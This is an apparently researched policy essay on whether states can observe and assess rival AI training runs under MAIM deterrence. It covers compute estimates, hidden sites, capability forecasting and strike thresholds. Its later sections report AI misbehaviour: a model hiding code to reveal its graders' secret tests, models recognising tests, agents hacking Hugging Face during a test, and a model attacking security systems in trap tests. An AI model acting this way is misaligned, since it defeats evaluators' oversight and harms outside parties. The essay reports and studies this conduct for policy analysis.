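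The ceiling is especially uncertain for China because American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell there, and customs records don't reliably count the chips that are smuggled in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce its controls and learn how buyers get round them, the American government needs something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which sellers have to establish who their buyers are. A company can also rent chips remotely, including chips in a third country, so a rival's training run may take place outside its own territory.

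Even a perfect record of purchases would not show what a buyer did with the chips, and the type of chip is only a weak clue. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. But they may train on Chinese chips, at extra cost, when they cannot get Western ones. An analyst who saw a building full of Huawei chips therefore could not conclude that its owner was only running models for customers.

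Press reports of planned purchases also need careful reading. The Chinese company DeepSeek is reportedly planning a data centre of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the size of the order and the chip model are undisclosed. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) gives a model and a figure of at least 160,000 chips, apparently for the same site. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so counting them as two confirmations would repeat a mistake that allied intelligence services made over Iraq.

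### People, papers and intercepted messages

A company that suddenly hires many specialists, or whose best-known researchers stop appearing in public, may be starting something new, but it may also just be growing or losing people to a competitor. Few writers on verification have pursued this kind of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that two, both with Aaron Scher as lead author, would monitor where researchers work.

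Published papers can give details about a training run that outsiders rarely get. Meta disclosed that it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and that the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. But developers choose what to publish, usually after the work is finished, and a developer who wanted to hide a run would leave it out.

Intercepted messages and human sources provide the most direct evidence of purpose, because a developer's staff usually know what they are training and why. One intercepted budget or schedule might settle a question that years of photographs could not. But such material is hard to get, and it is hard to know whether to trust it. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how small a site signals intelligence could find, because an operator who wants to hide a site can suppress its signals.

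A leaked transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, shows how hard it can be to decide whether to trust a source. It describes the company's computing infrastructure, training methods and the quality of Huawei's hardware in unusual detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares the main technical claims with public disclosures, research papers and supply-chain data. This is a sensible way to catch claims that make no technical sense, but a well-informed fabricator would pass the test. Analysts had also judged the mobile laboratories that Curveball invented to be technically workable.

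### Hidden and scattered sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1,000-chip site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside.

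The evidence for the 10 MW detection threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher, Joshua Clymer, whose automatic classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

They would also have to deal with deliberate concealment, which Clymer's test did not cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) judges that a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips.

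*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training run on the seabed. It finds that a state could supply enough power to 100,000 H100s there and cool them easily, but that repairs would be much harder. Meta's Llama 3 cluster broke down about once every three hours, and technicians often fix faults in such clusters by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule under the sea. The builders would also need large cable-laying ships and shipyards that can make pressure vessels, and foreign governments can watch both. The paper concludes that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in a building disguised as another kind of industrial site.

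A state could also spread the run over several sites. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so developers normally keep them close together. In distributed training, they connect smaller sites by fibre-optic cable and use methods that require less communication. Scher and Thiergart point out that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW, enough to host part of such a run. They think a state could covertly assemble hundreds of megawatts this way, though not easily.

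Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives three reasons for less concern: few companies own enough chips, cloud providers know who is renting large numbers of them, and each site in a distributed run would still be too big to keep secret. The first two apply mainly to a government monitoring its own companies, because it can demand their records, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to steal them. The third also applies to foreign observers, but it weakens if developers learn to work with smaller sites.

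China may be making progress on the networking. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a network connecting 40 Chinese cities opened in December 2025 and reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor repeating a Chinese claim, and its report does not establish that anyone has trained a leading model across those distances.

A state may not need to hide a building, because it could put the run in a known commercial data centre, where satellite images would show nothing new.

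### From a building to an amount of computation

An analyst who knows roughly what a site contains can estimate the training compute of a run there:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time × share of the site

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical top speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share is the fraction of the site's chips used only for this run.

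Suppose satellite pictures indicate that a site's computers draw 100 MW and the chips are similar to H100s. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s, with their servers and switches, need about 150 MW, so 100 MW supports about 70,000. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the site could perform about 7 × 10¹⁹ per second if every chip ran at top speed.

The remaining inputs are invisible from above. These ranges are assumptions, but plausible ones:

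| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of the site | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Time | 30 days | 180 days | 6 |

Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds and 180 days about 15.6 million, so the two extremes are:

low: 7 × 10¹⁹ × 0.2 × 0.1 × 2.6 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

high: 7 × 10¹⁹ × 0.5 × 1 × 15.6 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The high estimate is about 150 times the low one. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same photographs are consistent with a run as large as that record and with one less than a hundredth as large. Among the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵ and two more above 10²⁷. The whole range lies above 10²⁴ and below 10²⁷, but it includes 10²⁵, so the estimate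 can't show whether the run would exceed that limit.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. If they are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% of estimates runs from about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is more reasonable to give a minister, but it still spans a factor of ten.

It also leaves out some sources of error. The power figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more. The speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, but as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest runs now use less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. If this run does too, every figure above should double.

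The largest source of doubt is how much of the site a training run uses, and better photographs would not help much with that. AI companies often rent their chips from cloud providers, and Epoch AI says that it sometimes does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, even when it has analysed the site perfectly. How long a run lasts is nearly as hard to estimate. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, and several one-month runs could have started and finished in that time. A government satellite might pass over every day, but turning fans would show only that the chips were busy, not what they were computing.

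A human source who knew the number of chips and the dates of the run could narrow the estimate much more. Meta's published figures for Llama 3, 16,384 H100s over 54 days, give a maximum of about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that period. At 20% to 50% utilisation, the chips would have performed between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the range of estimates would have shrunk from a factor of 150 to a factor of 2.5.

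The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much computation a hidden site could perform. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s. Running at 50% utilisation for 180 days, that cluster would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a small fraction of the largest known run but exceeds two of the proposed limits.

### What the chips are doing

The size of a site is poor evidence of its purpose, because developers can switch chips between training, experiments and serving customers without changing anything visible from outside.

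Electricity use may show whether a site is training a model or serving customers. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second. This produces a regular pulse in the site's power consumption, while customer requests arrive irregularly and produce no such pulse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the pulse even when it drifts or the operator tries to disguise it, and tests the method on simulated data. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause a false detection. The method also requires a meter on the site's power supply, which an outside government could probably get only through agreed inspection or a very well-placed spy.

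Even a perfect detector of training would miss part of what advocates of MAIM worry about. Much of the work in an intelligence recursion would be running existing models to write code, plan experiments and study the results. Meter readings from this work might look more like those from serving customers than those from training. A site could play a central part in a recursion during weeks when no large training run was under way.

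Secrecy is a warning sign, but it has many innocent explanations. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* explains that companies keep their best systems to themselves because they need time to test them, and that a company whose AI can do the work of engineers may prefer to keep that advantage from its competitors. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds reasons that would alarm a rival. A government might press a company to use its AI for national security, and military projects are secret by default. A company close to automating its research might also hide its progress to avoid a government takeover, or tighten security to keep foreign spies from stealing the model, though a company would also have reason to protect a model that was valuable but not dangerous.

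The following observations might reasonably raise suspicion, but each has an ordinary explanation:

| Observation | Why it might be alarming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A country buys far more chips than its known services need | It is preparing a very large run | It expects tighter export controls or is building a national cloud service |
| Guards, walls and staff vetting appear at a data centre | It houses a secret project | The owner is protecting expensive chips and trade secrets |
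| A leading company stops releasing its best models | It is using them to automate AI research | It is still testing them, or does not want to help competitors |
| Well-known researchers stop publishing | Their work has become classified | Their employer has restricted publication for commercial reasons |
| A company cuts back its services to customers | It needs the chips for a large run | Demand has fallen, or it is training its next commercial model |
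| Military officials visit or help to pay for the site | The model is meant for weapons | They are buying translation, logistics or cyber defence |
| The declared use would occupy only part of the hardware | The rest is doing something undeclared | The owner built for growth that has not arrived |

The explanation about national cloud services is plausible. China has a national programme, "East Data, West Computing", to expand its computing capacity. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that the country had 633 large and very large data centres by 2023. A foreign analyst would therefore see a lot of construction and chip buying in China even if nobody there were pursuing superintelligence.

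Several of these signs also tend to appear together for a single reason. A company that decides to protect its trade secrets may hire guards, restrict publication and delay its releases, all within a few months. An analyst who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would be much too confident.

Suspicion should be lower if thousands of outside customers use most of a site's chips, if the company releases its models soon after training them, or if foreign engineers come and go freely. None of this is conclusive, because a real commercial service can share a building with a secret project. But to fake all of it, a state would have to give up much of its computing capacity to paying customers and let many strangers near the project, so these signs are better evidence than an official's assurance.

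Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals will have "ample confirmation" of a state's belligerent intentions if it hardens its AI projects against attack and keeps refusing to negotiate or open them to scrutiny after those rivals have begun to escalate. Refusing to talk at that stage would be a bad sign. Hardening is more difficult to interpret, because a public threat to sabotage AI projects gives every developer a reason to fortify, including those with nothing to hide. MAIM could therefore make hardening, one of its own warning signs, less reliable.

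### Can states see enough for MAIM to work?

Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on better observation than states are likely to achieve. His article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, appeared in August 2025 in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. Arnold's main objection is that chips, compute and data centres are poor proxies for progress. A new algorithm, a new model architecture or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much, and none of these is a physical structure that outsiders can see.

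He also expects development to be too scattered to follow. At least a dozen laboratories in the United States are working on leading models, some at several sites, and there are more in allied countries such as France. American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones. Arnold describes their security as "shockingly lax", whereas leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on its own counterintelligence. But Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which anyone can then examine.

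Another drawback of espionage, in his account, is that a spy close enough to monitor a project is often close enough to steal from it, so the state being watched may treat monitoring as theft. That state also has a reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced, to avoid sabotage.

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American analysts mistake the stockpile for a sign that China is surging ahead. In his example of a missed threat, the analysts fail to notice a powerful new Chinese model architecture in time.

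Arnold's real case is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It took considerably less money and infrastructure to develop than leading American models, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. Its release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The publication took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not given adequate warning.

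That last step is uncertain, because officials may be surprised either when nobody warned them or when they did not read the warning, and the agencies' files on DeepSeek are not public. R1 was also catching up with American models, and its makers published it, so the episode does not show that a country can secretly build something more advanced than anyone else has. The episode does support Arnold's point about proxies, because an observer who had counted DeepSeek's chips correctly could still have underestimated what the company would make with them.

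In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics that frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They also argued that security at most laboratories is so weak that a capable state could read their internal information. Satellite evidence largely supports them about the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also says it is hard to hide the chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating.

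According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For the next few years, the first model with a dangerous new ability will therefore probably come from a site that satellites can see. This is a strong reason to worry less about hidden projects, but it will weaken with time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. A second or third country might then reach the same point with a cluster small enough to hide.

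This reply is much weaker on the question of what a training run is for. Hendrycks and Khoja rely here on developers having poor security, since only someone who can read internal messages is likely to learn whether people are still involved in the research. Outsiders may have that access today, at least in American laboratories, but a developer that took the threat of sabotage seriously would make cutting it off an early priority.

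MAIM's proponents concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states toward "early or miscalculated escalation". They reply that the race to build superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. That is partly right, because rivals would be frightened and badly informed in any case. But MAIM encourages them to prepare to act on their fears, and a government that already has a sabotage plan may be less willing to wait for better evidence.

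## Judging how dangerous a model will be before it is finished

An intelligence service could correctly work out the size and purpose of a foreign training run and still be wrong about whether the finished model will be dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict particular abilities from the size of a run. Even developers, who can test their own models as often as they like, are often unsure what those models can do.

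### What the size of a run predicts

During the main training run, a language model guesses the next fragment of a text over and over again, and the training process adjusts its weights to improve the guesses. Researchers call the average error the loss. They have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and they describe the curve with formulas called scaling laws. A simple one is:

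loss = E + a ÷ Cᵇ

C is training compute, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs, and E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A developer can forecast the loss of a large run fairly well by extending the curve from a series of small ones. To do the same, a foreign analyst would need the constants for that developer's data and methods, and outsiders rarely have them.

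Even a perfect forecast of loss would not settle whether the model will be dangerous. Loss is an average over all the training text, whereas a rival government worries about specific abilities, such as breaking into the computers that control a power grid. Such an ability may appear quite suddenly while the average improves slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 50 steps and one failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which would make the change less abrupt.

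*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, leaves open whether AI will improve gently or abruptly as developers spend more on it. It also describes a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as hacking. It lists the amount of computing needed to reach key thresholds as an open question. But it points out that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first developer to cross one threshold may well be the first to cross others. That would help an intelligence service decide which projects to watch, but not predict when a particular ability will appear.

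The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling as developers find better algorithms. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Over two years, that range would cut the compute needed to between about a third and a twenty-eighth of its starting level. The hidden cluster of 5,000 chips discussed earlier could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. If the trend continued and its owner kept up with the best methods, a six-month run on the same cluster two years from now could match one that takes between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. The upper figure is about twice the largest known run.

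Training compute can be a poor guide to capability, even among one company's models. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI had apparently gained more from improving the later stages of training than it would have from a larger main run. An analyst who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order, much as anyone who judged DeepSeek-R1 by its maker's chips would have underrated it.

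In a more recent example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that figure. A foreign analyst could not have detected the acceleration by counting Anthropic's chips.

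METR's main estimate had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. METR had these doubts even after spending weeks with the developer's records, and they concern the process that MAIM's advocates most want to deter.

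### Abilities that developers add later

The main run produces a raw model, which developers then train further, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. They may also connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it reason for longer before it answers. Pruet and colleagues observe that longer reasoning makes it harder to know what a model can do, because a model may fail at many tasks when it reasons briefly but succeed when it reasons for longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that low test scores can hide risks that appear only when someone gives the model tools or builds it into a larger system.

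OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs AI tests, gave it ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. Ordinary people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, used for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. These preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations so that it could build on earlier work.

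| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More computing does not explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. In the standard set-up, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

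OpenAI had already misjudged one of its own models in this way. Its staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, did badly on the same games, because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. They then found that turning on two settings tripled its scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When Astra came out, many reports still compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard set-up. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison.

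Success at puzzle games is not dangerous, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI. But a tester looking for dangerous abilities could just as easily miss them by choosing the wrong set-up. A foreign service trying to predict those abilities would have to guess which tools, settings and further training the developer will use after the main run ends.

### Three and a half weeks with Astra

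OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

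On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it still described its evidence as preliminary. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first of its models at that level.

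OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

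This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the attacks worked on real software. OpenAI still needed judgement to reach the designation, because its published examples cover browser software and one operating system, while the first condition refers to *many* critical systems. OpenAI needed 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, even though it had a working model, outside experts and as many attempts as it wanted.

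Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to test, since an attack either works or fails. A government that fears superintelligence wants to know about abilities that lack such a clear sign of success, such as choosing a fruitful direction for AI research or outwitting a rival's generals.

### When the measurement itself is in doubt

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model a collection of software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, but that does not mean it can work unsupervised for two hours.

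In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates, depending on how it counted such attempts:

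| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. METR said none of the three estimates was robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That was probably sensible, but this kind of judgement fails when a model breaks the trend, which is the case a rival government would most want to know about.

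METR usually counts cheating as failure because it wants to know whether the model can do the assigned work. It is not obvious whether a government should do the same, because a government worried about losing control of AI might be more alarmed by a model that finds ways around its instructions.

Time horizons are also hard to extrapolate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who assumed that every tenfold increase was equally hard could badly misjudge how soon a rival would achieve the next one.

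Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. This gives some support to Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use it. If he is right, analysts who rely on benchmarks will tend to raise false alarms about automated research. They would be no less likely to miss a narrow ability such as Astra's.

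Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes reassuring results harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists describes this behaviour as a growing problem, and METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI then built traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to better training, and it may well be right. But METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might just have learned to avoid detection. Its staff thought checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

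### Precautionary labels and measured harm

A company may label a model dangerous because it has shown that the model is dangerous or because it cannot rule that out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, a level meant for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It did so as a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could give such help.

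In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices carry out practical tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. Of the 153 participants, some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI on the success rate could be anything from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a rise of six would nearly double the rate. The trial also provides no evidence about trained scientists working for a government. Models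 have improved a great deal since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

OpenAI's precaution may still have been reasonable. The label led to extra safeguards, which cost the company some money and caused its users some inconvenience, and fairly weak evidence is enough to justify measures like those. A foreign government that took the label as proof of danger would be using it for a decision with far greater downsides.

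The exact wording of such statements therefore matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "treating" its models as High in biology and cybersecurity. In August the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and in September it said it believed Astra was. A busy official could easily reduce all three to "OpenAI says its models are dangerous". American officials dropped a similar qualification in 2002, when they removed "we assess" from the key judgements on Iraq.

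### Whether outsiders always know less

If a developer with full access is unsure how dangerous a model will be, a foreign intelligence service will probably be even less sure. The service usually cannot run the model, does not know what further training its owner plans, and may not know which of the model's test results to trust. But outsiders have several sources of information that might narrow the gap.

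One way to judge an unfinished model is to study the developer's earlier releases. Anyone can test a public model, and a developer's next one will usually be better at roughly the same things. But this method misses the newest models, which companies keep to themselves for a time. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, who points out that the recent acceleration is visible only if you count unreleased models. Infobae's account of the Anthropic study partly supports him. An earlier company document had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

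Accidents can also reveal what an unreleased model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An intelligence service watching the right networks might have noticed the attack before OpenAI understood it, but would have had trouble identifying the cause. According to Fortune (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and another model that OpenAI had neither released nor named. An observer could have blamed Sol alone and missed the unreleased model, which played a key part, or blamed human hackers and learned nothing about AI.

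Stolen test results would be more valuable still, especially where a developer keeps its evidence secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published version of its study, saying the details could help other developers move faster. A spy who obtained the full version would know much more than the public. But according to Infobae, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data, and the spy's government would have the same difficulty. A thief who copied OpenAI's files on Astra on 7 August would likewise have found the question still unsettled. And a stolen table that gave Sol's time horizon as 270 hours, without the note about cheating, would leave a government worse informed than if it had no table.

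An outsider might judge a model's danger better than its developer when the developer has reasons to underrate it. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release and bring in regulators. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its hacking abilities. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was studying it. A foreign intelligence service has no stake in the product. It may also know things the developer does not, such as which of its own country's military networks are easiest to break into.

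A company's admission that its model is dangerous deserves some weight, because the admission does the company some harm, but it does not deserve complete trust. The Federation of American Scientists describes sceptics who think AI companies make grand claims partly to keep investors interested. Intelligence services have biases too, and as the Iraq case showed, a service that has missed one threat may be too quick to see the next. Rendall and colleagues expect different governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. Two governments with the same stolen file might well disagree about whether the model in it was dangerous.

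None of this settles how dangerous a model still in training will be once it is finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists forecasting what models will be able to do as a question that still needs research.

The best evidence also tends to arrive late. Before a run, an outsider can estimate little more than its size. During the run, the developer can test unfinished versions, and a spy might steal the results. The most convincing tests come once a working model has tools attached. By then its weights may have been copied to other sites, where they would survive the destruction of the original data centre. Waiting for a public release may also be too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a company's own tests. A foreign service that wanted to stop Astra's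 main training run would have had to decide before OpenAI had the results that worried the company in August.

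## How probable must the danger be before a strike makes sense?

While a foreign training run is still under way, a government can at best estimate the probability that the finished model will be dangerous. Whether that probability is high enough to justify a strike depends on how much harm the model might do, whether the strike would prevent that harm, and how the rival would respond.

### From a warning to a probability

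Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts from the base rate, which here is the share of large training runs that are dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of large runs are dangerous, and that an intelligence service flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 15% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and the service flags 80 of them. It also flags 285 of the 1,900 harmless runs. Only 80 of the 365 flagged runs are dangerous, or about 22%:

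(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 0.22

Even if an intelligence service catches 80% of dangerous runs, a run it flags is much less than 80% likely to be dangerous, because harmless runs are so common that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. A minister who hears the 80% figure could easily mistake it for the probability that a flagged run is dangerous.

If a second service with the same error rates also flags the run, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the probability rises to about 60%. If both services rely on the same informant, the probability stays at 22%. Several governments' assessments of Iraq appeared to confirm one another because they shared a source.

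False alarms also accumulate. The chance that the service flags at least one of 20 harmless runs is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%, so a state that struck every flagged run would almost certainly attack a harmless one before long.

Nobody knows the base rate, because no run has yet produced a superintelligence and there are no past cases to count. The same flag would make a run about 5% likely to be dangerous if the base rate were 1%, and 57% likely if it were 20%. Two ministers could fully accept the same intelligence report and still differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the danger, because they held different views about AI before they read it.

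### The strike threshold

A simple calculation shows how high the probability has to be. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the run is dangerous.
- D is the loss the state would suffer if the danger came about.
- q is the chance that a strike would avert a real danger.
- K is the cost of striking, including retaliation.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is pD. If it strikes, it pays K whether or not the run was dangerous. It also still suffers D if the danger is real and the strike fails to avert it, so its expected loss is K + p(1 − q)D. Striking is better when

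K + p(1 − q)D < pD

which simplifies to

p > K/(qD)

The right-hand side is the threshold. The units of K and D don't matter as long as they are the same. These examples are invented:

| K | q | D | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

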